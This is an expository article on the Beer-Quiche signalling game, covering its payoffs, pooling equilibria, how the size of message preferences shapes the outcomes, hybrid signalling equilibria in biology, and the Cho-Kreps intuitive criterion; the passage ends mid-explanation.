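# The Beer-Quiche signalling game and how small message costs select its equilibria

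## The game and its two equilibria

Beer-Quiche is a two-player game from economic theory about what one person can infer from another's choices. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced it in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), and lecturers still use it as a small example of a game with more equilibria than seem plausible. The first player is one of two types, surly or a wimp, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The second player sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to start a duel. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own plan. Beer-Quiche has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which both types choose beer and one in which both choose quiche. Cho and Kreps thought the quiche equilibrium implausible.

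The Beer-Quiche game is a signalling game. An informed player, the sender, chooses a message, and an uninformed player, the receiver, sees it and responds, which ends the game. The sender's private information is called the sender's type. Chance draws the type before anyone moves, with probabilities, called the prior, that both players know. Each player's payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player, may depend on the type, the message and the response. The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1967 that ordinary game theory could handle private information by including this opening draw (Bearman, 2023, *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*).

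A message in this sense need not be words. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, give the example of a used-car seller who knows the car is sound and offers a warranty, because the owner of a bad car would find the same warranty expensive. They also mention workers who acquire education to show their ability, buyers of insurance who accept a large deductible because they expect few claims, and deer that grow outsized antlers. Each of these messages is costly, and the cost differs between types. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of MIT course slides, uses this cost to distinguish signalling games from cheap talk, where the message affects payoffs only through the response. Beer-Quiche falls between the two, because breakfast matters to the sender but matters less than the duel.

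### The story and the payoffs

The breakfasts come from *Real Men Don't Eat Quiche*, a 1982 satire on stereotypes of masculinity by the American humorist Bruce Feirstein, which spent 55 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list. *The Beer-Quiche Game*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, traces the set-up to the book and notes that the game has lasted much longer than the book. Later writers sometimes rename the types "strong" and "weak", or "tough" and "wimpy", without changing anything else.

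In the original game, the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. Surly senders like beer and wimps like quiche. A sender gets 1 point for having their preferred breakfast, plus 2 points for avoiding a duel. The receiver wants to fight wimps and leave surly senders alone, and gets 1 point for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. Ray (2006), in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, draws the game as a tree with eight endings. The table lists the payoffs at each ending, with the sender's first.

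| Sender's type | Breakfast | Receiver duels | Receiver does not duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surly (probability 0.9) | Beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Surly | Quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wimp (probability 0.1) | Beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Wimp | Quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

A duel lowers the sender's payoff by 2 in every row, and this loss is the stake. For a fixed response by the receiver, the surly sender gains 1 by choosing beer over quiche, and the wimp loses 1. The two types' message preferences are therefore +1 and −1. The stake is twice the size of either, so both types would give up their favourite breakfast to avoid a duel that was otherwise certain.

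The receiver's payoff does not depend on the breakfast, so breakfast matters to the receiver only as evidence of the sender's type. A receiver who thinks the sender is a wimp with probability *m* expects *m* from a duel and 1 − *m* from leaving the sender alone. The receiver therefore duels if *m* is above one half, refrains if it is below, and is indifferent at one half. Based on the prior alone, *m* is 0.1 and the receiver refrains.

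### Strategies, beliefs and unused messages

A strategy for the sender specifies a breakfast for each type, or a probability of each breakfast if the type randomises. A strategy for the receiver specifies a response to both beer and quiche, even if the receiver never expects to see one of them.

The receiver also holds a belief after each breakfast, which is the probability that the sender is a wimp. Where possible, this belief must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In an exercise from Du's *Signaling Games* (2023), the surly sender drinks beer with probability 0.9 and the wimp with probability 0.3. With the original prior of 0.1 on the wimp, 100 senders would include 81 surly beer drinkers and 3 wimps who drink beer, so a beer drinker is a wimp with probability 3/84, or about 0.04. The quiche eaters would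 be 9 surly senders and 7 wimps, so a quiche eater is a wimp with probability 7/16. That is far above the prior but below the one half that would make a duel worthwhile.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that fit together. Wolitzky's definition for signalling games has three parts:

1. Each type of sender chooses a message that is best for that type, given how the receiver responds to every message.
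2. After any message that some type sends, the receiver's response is best given the belief that Bayes' rule produces.
3. After any message that no type sends, the receiver's response is best given *some* belief about who sent it.

The third part of the definition covers unused messages. If both types always drink beer, quiche is unused, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the receiver's belief after quiche. The definition therefore allows any belief in that case. The receiver's response to quiche still matters, because each type compares beer with what would happen after quiche.

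Equilibria of signalling games fall into three groups according to how much the message reveals. In a pooling equilibrium all types send the same message, as when the surly sender and the wimp both drink beer, and the receiver learns nothing. In a separating equilibrium each type sends a different message, such as beer from the surly sender and quiche from the wimp, and the receiver learns the type for certain. All other equilibria are semi-separating. For example, the surly sender might always drink beer while the wimp tosses a coin to choose between beer and quiche, so that quiche reveals the wimp and beer leaves the receiver unsure.

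### Solving the game

Write *b* for the probability that the receiver duels after beer and *q* for the probability of a duel after quiche. The surly sender expects 3 − 2*b* from beer and 2 − 2*q* from quiche. The wimp expects 2 − 2*b* from beer and 3 − 2*q* from quiche. Comparing these, the surly sender prefers beer unless beer raises the risk of a duel by more than one half, and the wimp prefers quiche unless quiche raises the risk by more than one half. The threshold is one half because the favourite breakfast is worth 1 and the duel costs 2. (The receiver's own threshold, a belief of one half, comes from the receiver's payoffs and has no connection with this one.)

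So the sender's behaviour depends only on the difference *q* − *b*, the extra danger of quiche:

- above 1/2, both types drink beer;
- between −1/2 and 1/2, each type has its favourite;
- below −1/2, both types eat quiche.

At exactly 1/2, the wimp is indifferent and the surly sender drinks beer. At exactly −1/2, the surly sender is indifferent and the wimp eats quiche. We still need to check which of these cases agree with what the receiver would do.

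**Separation.** The game has no equilibrium in which the two types always choose different breakfasts. Suppose that each type has its favourite, so that the surly sender drinks beer and the wimp eats quiche. The receiver then duels after quiche and never after beer. The wimp earns 1 by eating quiche and fighting, but would earn 2 by drinking beer and passing for surly, so the wimp switches. *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) gives the same argument for a version with other payoffs, in which the wimp gets less than zero from quiche and would get zero from beer. The reverse arrangement also fails, because the surly sender would choose quiche only if *q* − *b* were at most −1/2, and the wimp would choose beer only if it were at least 1/2.

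The wimp never randomises in equilibrium when nine tenths of senders are surly. The wimp would be indifferent only if the probability of a duel were exactly one half higher after quiche than after beer, and at that difference the surly sender always drinks beer. Any quiche eater would then be a wimp, so the receiver would duel after quiche for certain and would have to duel after beer half the time to keep the wimp indifferent. The receiver would do that only if a beer drinker were equally likely to be a wimp or surly. But all the surly senders drink beer, so the chance that a beer drinker is a wimp is at most 0.1. The receiver therefore never duels after beer, and the wimp is not indifferent. If wimps were in the majority, a semi-separating equilibrium would exist.

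**A surly sender who randomises.** The surly sender randomises only if the probability of a duel is exactly one half higher after beer than after quiche. At that difference the wimp always eats quiche, so only surly senders drink beer and the receiver has no reason to duel after it. This contradicts the assumption that a duel is more likely after beer. The argument holds for any prior. The two types also cannot randomise at once, because the wimp is indifferent only when the probability of a duel is one half higher after quiche than after beer.

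Only pooling is left.

**Both types drink beer.** The receiver learns nothing from beer, so they believe that the sender is a wimp with probability 0.1 and do not duel. The surly sender earns 3, the highest payoff in the table, and has no reason to switch. The wimp earns 2 and would get 3 − 2*q* from quiche, where *q* is the probability that the receiver duels a quiche eater. The wimp therefore gains nothing by switching if *q* is at least 1/2, which requires the receiver to believe that a quiche eater is a wimp with probability at least 1/2.

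**Both types eat quiche.** The receiver again learns nothing and does not duel. The wimp earns 3 and cannot gain by switching to beer. The surly sender earns 2 and would get 3 − 2*b* from beer, where *b* is the probability that the receiver duels a beer drinker. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium if *b* is at least one half, which is optimal for the receiver if they believe that a beer drinker is a wimp with probability at least one half.

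Each case is strictly a family of equilibria, which differ in what the receiver believes and does after seeing the unused breakfast. If the receiver then believes the sender is weak with any probability above one half, up to 1, the receiver duels for certain. At exactly one half the receiver is indifferent, and any duel probability from 1/2 to 1 supports the equilibrium. These differences don't affect what happens, because nobody chooses the unused breakfast. An equilibrium outcome is the set of probabilities of the things that actually happen, and Beer-Quiche has exactly two, the beer outcome and the quiche outcome.

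The receiver is right nine times out of ten in either equilibrium, and so gets 0.9. In the beer outcome the surly sender gets 3 and the wimp 2, while in the quiche outcome the surly sender gets 2 and the wimp 3. Bearman calculates the average over types as 2.9 with beer and 2.1 with quiche, a gap that arises only because surly senders are more common than wimps. Neither outcome is better for everyone, so one cannot reject the quiche outcome on the ground that all the players would prefer the beer outcome.

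### A threat that costs nothing

Bearman also writes the game as a single table in which each player commits to a complete plan at the start. Each player has four plans that involve no randomising. The entries are average payoffs, with the sender's listed first.

| Receiver's plan | Both drink beer | Each has its favourite | Each has the other's favourite | Both eat quiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
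| Always duel | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Duel after quiche only | 2.9, 0.9 | 2.8, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Duel after beer only | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.0 | 1.8, 1.0 | 2.1, 0.9 |
| Never duel | 2.9, 0.9 | 3.0, 0.9 | 2.0, 0.9 | 2.1, 0.9 |

In the bottom row, the receiver never duels, so the sender's best plan is for each type to have its favourite breakfast, for an average payoff of 3.0. Against that plan, the receiver does better by duelling quiche eaters, who are all wimps, and its payoff rises from 0.9 to 1.0. A wimp who eats quiche now faces a duel, so the sender's best plan becomes beer for both types, which averages 2.9 instead of 2.8. Neither player can then gain by changing plan, and the receiver gets 0.9, the same as if it never duelled.

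In the column where both types drink beer, the receiver gets 0.9 either from duelling only after quiche or from never duelling, because neither type eats quiche. But if the receiver never duels, the wimp switches to quiche and the beer outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The column where both types eat quiche has the same tie, between never duelling and duelling only after beer. Each outcome depends on a threat to duel that the receiver never has to carry out, so making the threat does not lower the receiver's payoff.

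In a Nash equilibrium, each plan need only be a best reply to the other. Kreps and Sobel point out that a receiver could therefore deter a message by threatening to blow up the world in reply to it. Because the message is never sent, the receiver never has to carry out the threat. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes such threats, because no belief about the sender would make carrying them out worthwhile. It allows the threat of a duel in Beer-Quiche, because a receiver who believes strongly enough that the person with the unused breakfast is a wimp would want to fight. Kreps and Sobel speak of a receiver who "threatens with beliefs". Both outcomes of the game are therefore perfect Bayesian equilibria.

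### The belief behind the quiche outcome

Sequential equilibrium, a more demanding notion, does not help either. David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed it in 1982 to restrict beliefs at points that play never reaches. If every type sends every message with at least some tiny probability, even if only by accident, Bayes' rule applies everywhere. Beliefs in a sequential equilibrium must be the limit of beliefs computed in this way as the accidents become rarer, a condition called consistency. In signalling games this condition rules nothing out, because the definition leaves the relative frequency of the accidents free, and a suitable choice can produce any belief about who sent an unused message. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, notes that every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of such a game is also sequential, and Kreps and Sobel observe that consistency holds automatically.

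The quiche outcome requires wimps to be at least nine times as likely as surly senders to drink beer by mistake. Suppose a surly sender drinks beer by mistake with some tiny probability, and a wimp is *k* times as likely to do so. Because surly senders outnumber wimps nine to one, a beer drinker is a wimp with probability 0.1*k* / (0.9 + 0.1*k*). This reaches one half, the minimum at which the receiver is willing to duel, only when *k* is 9. If both types slipped equally often, the probability would be 0.1, the receiver would not duel, and surly senders would all switch to beer.

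The beer outcome needs the same factor of nine, this time for wimps straying to quiche. The two outcomes therefore have the same formal standing, and some of the unease about beliefs at unused messages applies to both. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that such beliefs are neither self-enforcing nor a convention, since the situation they concern never arises, and that theorists often choose them much as they choose strategies, without the justification that a strategy requires. Milchtaich would accept a response at an unreached point only if it is optimal under every belief consistent with the players' strategies. Neither outcome of Beer-Quiche meets that standard as it stands, because a receiver who believed that the straying sender was surly would be wrong to fight.

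The two equilibria differ in whether the receiver suspects the type that could gain by deviating. If both types drink beer and someone eats quiche, a receiver who suspects a wimp suspects the type with a motive. The wimp, who prefers quiche, could go from 2 to 3 by eating it without being challenged, while the surly sender already has 3 and could get at most 2. If both types eat quiche and someone drinks beer, the receiver still suspects a wimp, although only the surly sender could gain. He could go from 2 to 3 by drinking beer without being challenged, while the wimp already has 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, however the receiver responded.

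Ray calls the beliefs behind the quiche outcome odd for this reason, and Cho and Kreps based the intuitive criterion, a rule for discarding equilibria, on the same observation. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium both allow the outcome because neither restricts beliefs about an unused message according to who would want to send it. A receiver who sees someone drinking beer can therefore believe that this person is more likely than not one of the minority who prefer quiche.

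## How the size of the message preference shapes the equilibria

Replacing the original numbers with letters makes it easier to see which features of the game produce its two outcomes. Let *D* be the stake, the sender's loss from a duel. Let v_s be the surly sender's message preference, which is positive because surly senders prefer beer, and let v_w be the wimp's, which is negative because wimps prefer quiche. The size of the wimp's preference, |v_w|, is what a wimp gives up by drinking beer. Let *p* be the prior probability that the sender is surly. The original game has *D* = 2, preferences of +1 and −1, and *p* = 0.9. The receiver's payoffs are unchanged, so the receiver still duels whenever the sender is more likely than not to be a wimp.

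A message preference is a second-order cost or benefit if it is smaller than *D*, the payoff the sender loses in a duel. A preference of 1 is second-order if a duel lowers the sender's payoff by 2, but it would outweigh a loss of one half.

A surly sender gives up beer only if beer raises the probability of a duel by more than v_s/*D*, and a wimp gives up quiche only if quiche raises it by more than |v_w|/*D*. Both ratios are one half in the original game. If a type's preference is larger than *D*, its ratio is above 1. The probability of a duel cannot rise by that much, so that type has its favourite breakfast whatever the receiver does.

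The table gives the perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcomes for each combination, except in the borderline cases where *p* is one half or a preference equals the stake.

| Prior | Wimp's preference for quiche | Surly sender's preference for beer | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* above 1/2 | below *D* | below *D* | Both drink beer, or both eat quiche |
| *p* above 1/2 | below *D* | above *D* | Both drink beer |
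| *p* above 1/2 | above *D* | below *D* | Separation, or both eat quiche |
| *p* above 1/2 | above *D* | above *D* | Separation |
| *p* below 1/2 | below *D* | any size | Semi-separating |
| *p* below 1/2 | above *D* | any size | Separation |

In a talk on joint work with Josef Hofbauer, Pawlowitsch described a map of the same kind, in which the costs, the benefits and the prior vary. Their work covers both Beer-Quiche and games in which a single signal costs one type more than the other. Biologists mostly study the second kind.

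### Surly senders in the majority

Suppose that *p* is above one half and both preferences are below *D*, as in the original game. If both types drink beer, the receiver does not duel after beer. A wimp who switched to quiche would gain |v_w| from the breakfast and lose *D* times the probability of a duel. The beer outcome therefore holds as long as the receiver duels after quiche with probability at least |v_w|/*D*. Similarly, the quiche outcome holds as long as the receiver duels after beer with probability at least v_s/*D*.

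The weaker the sender's preference between breakfasts, the smaller the threat of a duel needed to keep both types choosing the same one. If a duel lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and the favourite breakfast adds 0.1, a 5% chance that switching leads to a duel is enough, and if the favourite adds only 0.01, a 0.5% chance is enough.

For the receiver to duel even occasionally, the receiver must believe that wimps are at least *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as surly senders to switch to the unused breakfast, where *p* is the share of surly senders. This ratio is nine in the original game and would be 1.5 if 60% of senders were surly. It does not depend on how strongly senders prefer one breakfast to the other. When breakfast hardly matters, a small chance of a duel is enough to deter senders from switching to beer in the quiche outcome, but the receiver must still hold the odd belief that wimps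 are more likely to switch.

The players also care less which outcome they are in as the message preferences shrink. The surly sender is better off by v_s in the beer outcome, the wimp is better off by |v_w| in the quiche outcome, and the receiver gets *p* in both. These differences vanish as the preferences approach zero, but there are still two outcomes.

If the surly sender's preference for beer exceeds *D*, the quiche outcome disappears, because no threat can stop surly senders from choosing beer. Wimps whose preference for quiche is below *D* then copy them, and everyone drinks beer.

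### Wimps who would rather fight than drink beer

When |v_w| is larger than *D*, wimps eat quiche whatever the receiver does. For example, if quiche is worth 3 to a wimp and avoiding a duel is worth 2, a wimp who eats quiche and fights gets 3, while one who drinks beer and avoids the duel gets 2. Surly senders can then drink beer safely, and the receiver, who duels only after quiche, always makes the right choice. This separating outcome is an equilibrium for every prior.

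The separating equilibrium, in which surly senders drink beer and wimps eat quiche, is the only equilibrium when wimps are in the majority. But if *p* is above one half and v_s is below *D*, there is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which both types eat quiche. Surly senders avoid beer because the receiver would take a beer drinker for a wimp and fight. This belief is stranger than the one in the original quiche equilibrium, because here a wimp would rather eat quiche and face a fight than drink beer and avoid one.

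A message is dominated for a type if its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff from some other message. Beer is dominated for wimps whose preference for quiche is stronger than their desire to avoid a fight. If the receiver never attributes a message to a type for which it is dominated, he must conclude that anyone drinking beer is surly. He then has no reason to fight a beer drinker, and separation is the only equilibrium outcome left. This requirement is weaker than the intuitive criterion because it compares the payoffs from the two breakfasts directly, without using those of any particular equilibrium.

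In the separating outcome, surly senders and wimps both have the breakfast they like, so neither bears a cost for being honest. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues explain in *Honest signalling made simple* why this need not conflict with the handicap principle, the biologist Amotz Zahavi's proposal that animals' signals are honest because they are costly. The cost that cheating *would* bring deters cheats, so an honest signaller may bear little or no cost. Their example is the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, whose broken facial spots indicate fighting ability. The markings probably cost very little to grow, but other wasps are more aggressive towards a weak wasp with a strong wasp's face.

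Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, go further and show that an honest signal can have a negative cost in equilibrium, as beer does for the surly sender, who enjoys it. They would speak of trade-offs instead of costs, whereas Chisausky and colleagues think the handicap idea holds if stated properly. In Beer-Quiche the disagreement is mostly about terminology, because both sides would check whether |v_w| exceeds *D*, and neither number is enough on its own.

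The stake could also differ between types. Chisausky and colleagues describe nestlings that all run the same risk from predators when they beg, but a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one. If surly senders and wimps lost different amounts from a duel, each type's threshold would be its own preference divided by its own stake, and a very mild dislike of beer could keep a wimp honest if he barely minded duels.

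### Wimps in the majority

In the remaining case, *p* is below one half and |v_w| is below *D*, so most senders are wimps, and a wimp would drink beer to avoid a certain duel.

The types cannot pool. If both drank beer, the receiver would duel after beer, and a wimp would switch to quiche, which he prefers and which can lead to nothing worse than a duel. If both ate quiche, the receiver would duel after quiche, and a surly sender would switch to beer for the same reason. Separation fails too, because a wimp would drink beer, giving up |v_w|, to avoid losing *D*. The surly sender cannot randomise either, for the reason given in the original game, which holds for any prior and for preferences of any size. The surly sender must therefore drink beer while the wimp randomises.

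This fixes everything else:

1. Only wimps eat quiche, so the receiver always duels after quiche.
2. A wimp randomises only if the two breakfasts are equally good. Quiche costs a wimp *D*, through the certain duel. Beer costs |v_w| plus *D* times the probability of a duel. The two are equal when the receiver duels after beer with probability 1 − |v_w|/*D*.
3. The receiver duels some beer drinkers and spares others only if beer drinkers are equally likely to be surly or wimps. A fraction *p* of all senders are surly, so a fraction *p* must also be wimps who drink beer. Each wimp therefore drinks beer with probability *p*/(1 − *p*).

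Suppose *p* = 0.25, with the original stake of 2 and preferences of 1. Out of 100 senders, 25 are surly and all of them drink beer. Of the 75 wimps, 25 drink beer and 50 eat quiche. Half of the 50 beer drinkers are therefore wimps, and the receiver duels beer drinkers half the time. A wimp who drinks beer gives up 1 point by skipping quiche but has a 50% chance of avoiding the 2-point loss from a duel, so the expected payoff is the same as from eating quiche and fighting. A surly sender's expected payoff is 3 − 1 = 2.

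In these formulas, the share of wimps who drink beer depends only on the prior, so making beer more unpleasant for wimps does not reduce the number who drink it. If fewer did, most beer drinkers would be surly, the receiver would stop fighting them, and wimps would go back to beer. When beer becomes more unpleasant for wimps, the receiver instead fights beer drinkers less often. With a stake of 2, raising |v_w| from 1 to 1.8 lowers the chance of a duel after beer from 50% to 10%, and a third of wimps still drink it. Once |v_w| passes 2, no wimps drink beer.

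### Shrinking the preferences towards zero

The next table keeps *p* = 0.25 and *D* = 2 and varies only the wimp's preference. The fourth column compares the surly sender's payoff with the payoff from drinking beer and facing a duel for certain.

| Wimp's preference for quiche | Wimps who drink beer | Duel after beer | Surly sender's gain | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1/3 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
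| 1 | 1/3 | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 1/3 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The surly sender always gains exactly |v_w| from the signal, because a beer drinker escapes the duel with probability |v_w|/*D* and each escape is worth *D*. This gain depends on how much wimps dislike beer, and the surly senders' own liking for it adds nothing. Wimps gain nothing, since they do as well as they would by eating quiche and fighting. As the wimps' preference shrinks, so does the surly sender's gain.

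The receiver earns 1 − *p* throughout, the same as from ignoring breakfast and duelling everyone, even though breakfast carries information. The receiver's belief that the sender is a wimp starts at 0.75, rises to 1 after quiche and falls to 0.5 after beer. But information helps the receiver only if it makes a different response strictly better, and at 0.5 a duel is still as good as peace. The receiver gains only when |v_w| exceeds *D*, and then the payoff jumps from 0.75 to 1.

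So the amount of information in a signal can be a poor guide to its effect. Breakfast predicts type equally well whether the preference is 1 or 0.0001, but at 0.0001 the receiver fights practically everyone and the players are about as well off as if they could not communicate.

### Partly honest signals in biology

Biologists call an outcome like this a hybrid equilibrium, and they have used it to explain how animals communicate when their interests conflict. The standard explanation was the handicap principle, but under it, full honesty may be stable only if the signal costs so much that signallers and receivers would both have been better off if it had never evolved. Scientific American traces this difficulty to a 1997 paper by the theoretical biologist Carl Bergstrom and colleagues.

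*Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) offers an alternative that does not need significant signalling costs. High-quality animals always signal, low-quality ones sometimes do, and receivers respond to the signal only some of the time. According to UC Irvine's *Hunger game* (2013), the evolving populations in the researchers' simulations settle at a fixed ratio of honesty to dishonesty.

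To compare this with Beer-Quiche, suppose that signalling costs a strong animal *c* and a weak one *C*, where *c* < *C* < *D* and *D* is the stake. Most animals are weak, and the receiver wants to treat only strong ones well. By the same derivation as above, weak animals signal with probability *p*/(1 − *p*), the receiver treats a signaller well with probability *C*/*D*, and a strong animal gains *C* − *c*.

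But unlike Beer-Quiche with a majority of wimps, this game also has an equilibrium in which no animal signals. A strong animal that dislikes the signal will send it only if receivers respond, and because most animals are weak, a receiver who learns nothing from the signal has no reason to respond. This equilibrium does not depend on an odd belief. In Beer-Quiche, surly senders prefer beer, so they drink it even if the receiver ignores it. Biologists also face the question of how a population would ever leave the silent state.

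The formula also limits what "does not require significant signal costs" can mean. Partial honesty can exist at any cost above zero, but a signal that costs a weak animal 1% of the stake wins good treatment only 1% of the time. To an observer, receivers would seem to disregard such a signal nearly always.

Whether evolution would lead to the hybrid outcome depends on how populations change. A common assumption is the replicator dynamic, in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to how much better than average it does. Suppose that surly senders always drink beer and receivers always duel after quiche. When few receivers fight beer drinkers, beer-drinking wimps do well and multiply. Once more than *p*/(1 − *p*) of wimps drink beer, receivers do better by fighting beer drinkers, and that behaviour spreads until wimps do better with quiche. Beer-drinking wimps then become rarer and the cycle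 repeats. The swings around the equilibrium neither shrink nor grow, and the population's average behaviour over a full cycle equals the equilibrium mixture.

This stability is delicate, since chance in a finite population might push the circles outward until one of the behaviours was lost. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, tested this with simulations of individual animals that included random variation, and found that the hybrid outcome was both reachable and stable over a range of signal costs.

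Full honesty seems harder to reach than the hybrid. In a game with one signal and fixed costs like the one above, the two outcomes are never both possible, because full honesty needs *C* above *D* and the hybrid needs *C* below *D*. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, therefore simulated a setting that allowed both. They used John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, where one animal may signal that it needs a resource and another decides whether to hand it over. Evolution rarely led to full honesty through handicap signalling and far more often led to the partly honest hybrid.

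Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found much the same in Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers. Separation was unlikely to emerge under either the replicator dynamic or one in which players switch to the current best reply, while partly communicative mixtures played a large role. The result is more credible because it holds in two different games, though it still only concerns simulated and idealised populations.

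The white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird, is the best candidate from nature so far. Some females have male plumage, which helps them avoid harassment. Males correspond to surly senders, females to wimps, and male plumage to beer. Zollman, a co-author of the study, told the University of Washington that if all females mimicked males "they would end up being disbelieved", so only some "lie", and they are sometimes believed. The researchers built their model on existing behavioural data, so its agreement with the mixture of female plumages is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Jay Falk, the lead author, told Carnegie Mellon University that the model also predicts when the sexes should look completely different and when they should look the same, and hopes to test this.

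Each possibility has a counterpart in the map above. The sexes should look different if male plumage is worse for a female than the harassment, and alike if other birds would leave a male-plumed bird alone even when every female had that plumage. Whether only some females mimic males depends on the receiver's payoffs. If the sexes are equally common, a receiver who attacks only when a bird is more likely than not to be female would tolerate mimicry by every female. For only some females to mimic, receivers must attack at a lower probability. If they attacked whenever the chance of a female was above one third, mimicry would settle at half of the females, since one third of the male-plumed birds would then be female.

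## The intuitive criterion

The intuitive criterion restricts what a receiver may believe about the sender of an unused message. Cho and Kreps stated it for signalling games in general, and it tests one equilibrium at a time. The receiver knows what each type earns in that equilibrium, so he can work out which types could have done better by sending the unused message, and he must give the other types probability zero. An equilibrium fails if it holds only because the receiver gives positive probability to a type he should have ruled out.

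### The two steps

A response is reasonable if it is the receiver's best response under some belief about who sent the message. After beer, dueling and not dueling are both reasonable, but blowing up the world is not, because no belief would make it the best response.

For a given equilibrium and a given unused message, the criterion has two steps:

1. Take each type in turn and find the reasonable response that this type would like best. If even that response would leave the type with less than its equilibrium payoff, the message is equilibrium-dominated for the type. Strike the type off.
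2. Confine the receiver's beliefs to the types that remain, and find all the responses that are best under some such belief. If a remaining type would earn more than its equilibrium payoff under every one of these responses, including the worst, the equilibrium fails.

The same thing can be put in symbols, close to those of Kreps and Sobel. Let *T* be the set of all types, U(*t*) the equilibrium payoff of type *t*, and u(*t*, *s*, *a*) what the type gets from message *s* and response *a*. For any group of types *X*, let R(*s*, *X*) be the set of responses to *s* that are best under some belief confined to *X*. The struck-off types are

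B(*s*) = { *t* : u(*t*, *s*, *a*) < U(*t*) for every *a* in R(*s*, *T*) }.

The equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion if, for some unused message *s*, some type *t* outside B(*s*) has u(*t*, *s*, *a*) > U(*t*) for every *a* in R(*s*, *T* ∖ B(*s*)).

Both steps are cautious. The first keeps a type if some reasonable response by the receiver would give it at least its equilibrium payoff. The second rejects the equilibrium only if some remaining type would be sure to gain by sending the message. If the first step eliminates every type, no type had a motive to send the message and the second step has no types left to test, so the message gives no ground for rejecting the equilibrium.

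Wolitzky points out that a type cannot send a message in equilibrium if every reasonable response would leave it below its equilibrium payoff, so if other types send the message, Bayes' rule gives that type probability zero. The intuitive criterion extends this restriction to messages that nobody sends, where Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs.

### The verdict on beer and quiche

The next table applies both steps to the original game. The last column gives the payoff from the unused breakfast once the receiver has ruled out the other type and responds accordingly.

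| Equilibrium outcome | Unused breakfast | Type | Equilibrium payoff | Best payoff from the unused breakfast | Payoff after the other type is struck off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both eat quiche | Beer | Surly | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both eat quiche | Beer | Wimp | 3 | 2 | struck off |
| Both drink beer | Quiche | Surly | 3 | 2 | struck off |
| Both drink beer | Quiche | Wimp | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the quiche outcome, the first step rules out the wimp as a beer drinker, so the receiver must conclude that a beer drinker is surly and leave him alone. A surly sender then gains by drinking beer, so the quiche outcome fails the criterion.

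In the beer outcome, the first step rules out the surly sender as a possible quiche eater. The receiver must then conclude that anyone who eats quiche is a wimp, so he duels. A wimp therefore does better to keep to beer, and the outcome passes. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium required the receiver only to think a quiche eater at least as likely as not to be a wimp, but under the criterion he is certain of it.

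The only facts about an equilibrium that the intuitive criterion uses are the payoffs each type earns in it. Every quiche equilibrium gives the surly sender 2 and the wimp 3, whatever the receiver believes about beer, so the test gives the same result for all of them, and they fail. The beer equilibria also have the same payoffs as one another, and they all pass.

### The speech

Cho and Kreps motivated the criterion with a speech that a sender might make when departing from the equilibrium. In the quiche outcome, a surly sender who orders beer could argue that a wimp would have nothing to gain from doing so. By ordering quiche, a wimp gets his favourite breakfast and no duel, and no response to beer could make him better off than that. The sender therefore expects the receiver to conclude that he is surly and not fight him. He ordered beer because he would then have the breakfast he prefers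 without a duel.

In Wolitzky's general form of the speech, the sender says that his type must be one that could hope to gain, since otherwise he would have had no reason to send the message or make the speech. The sender does not have to say this, because the receiver also knows the payoffs and the equilibrium and can work out the argument when he sees the beer.

A wimp could make the same speech, so it is convincing only because it comes with a beer, which a wimp does not want. A wimp who drank beer and fully convinced the receiver would get 2, but he would get 3 by eating quiche in silence. He would therefore lose 1 point by lying even if the lie worked, which is exactly the value he places on having quiche instead of beer.

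In the equilibrium where both types drink beer, neither type can gain by eating quiche and giving a speech to explain it. A surly sender would do worse with quiche however the receiver responded. A wimp would gain if the receiver took him for surly, but the receiver knows that a surly sender has no reason to eat quiche. The receiver would therefore conclude that he is a wimp, and an honest explanation would only confirm it.

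### The equilibrium payoff as a benchmark

The surly sender's argument requires the receiver to know the equilibrium as well as the payoffs of the game. A wimp who expected to fight after quiche, but not after beer, would drink beer and get 2 instead of 1. Beer is therefore not dominated for the wimp in the ordinary sense, though it would be if he valued eating quiche more than avoiding a fight. It is dominated only relative to the 3 points he gets in the equilibrium where both types eat quiche and the receiver does not fight.

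Whether a message is equilibrium-dominated for a type depends on the equilibrium. Beer is equilibrium-dominated for the wimp in the quiche outcome, but the wimp drinks beer in the beer outcome. Kreps and Sobel describe the equilibrium in this kind of argument as "a sort of status quo", against which the receiver judges every deviation.

One can turn equilibrium dominance into ordinary dominance by changing the game. van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, builds a smaller game for each unused message, in which the sender chooses between that message and a guaranteed payment equal to the equilibrium payoff. For the quiche outcome, the sender's payoffs in the smaller game are these:

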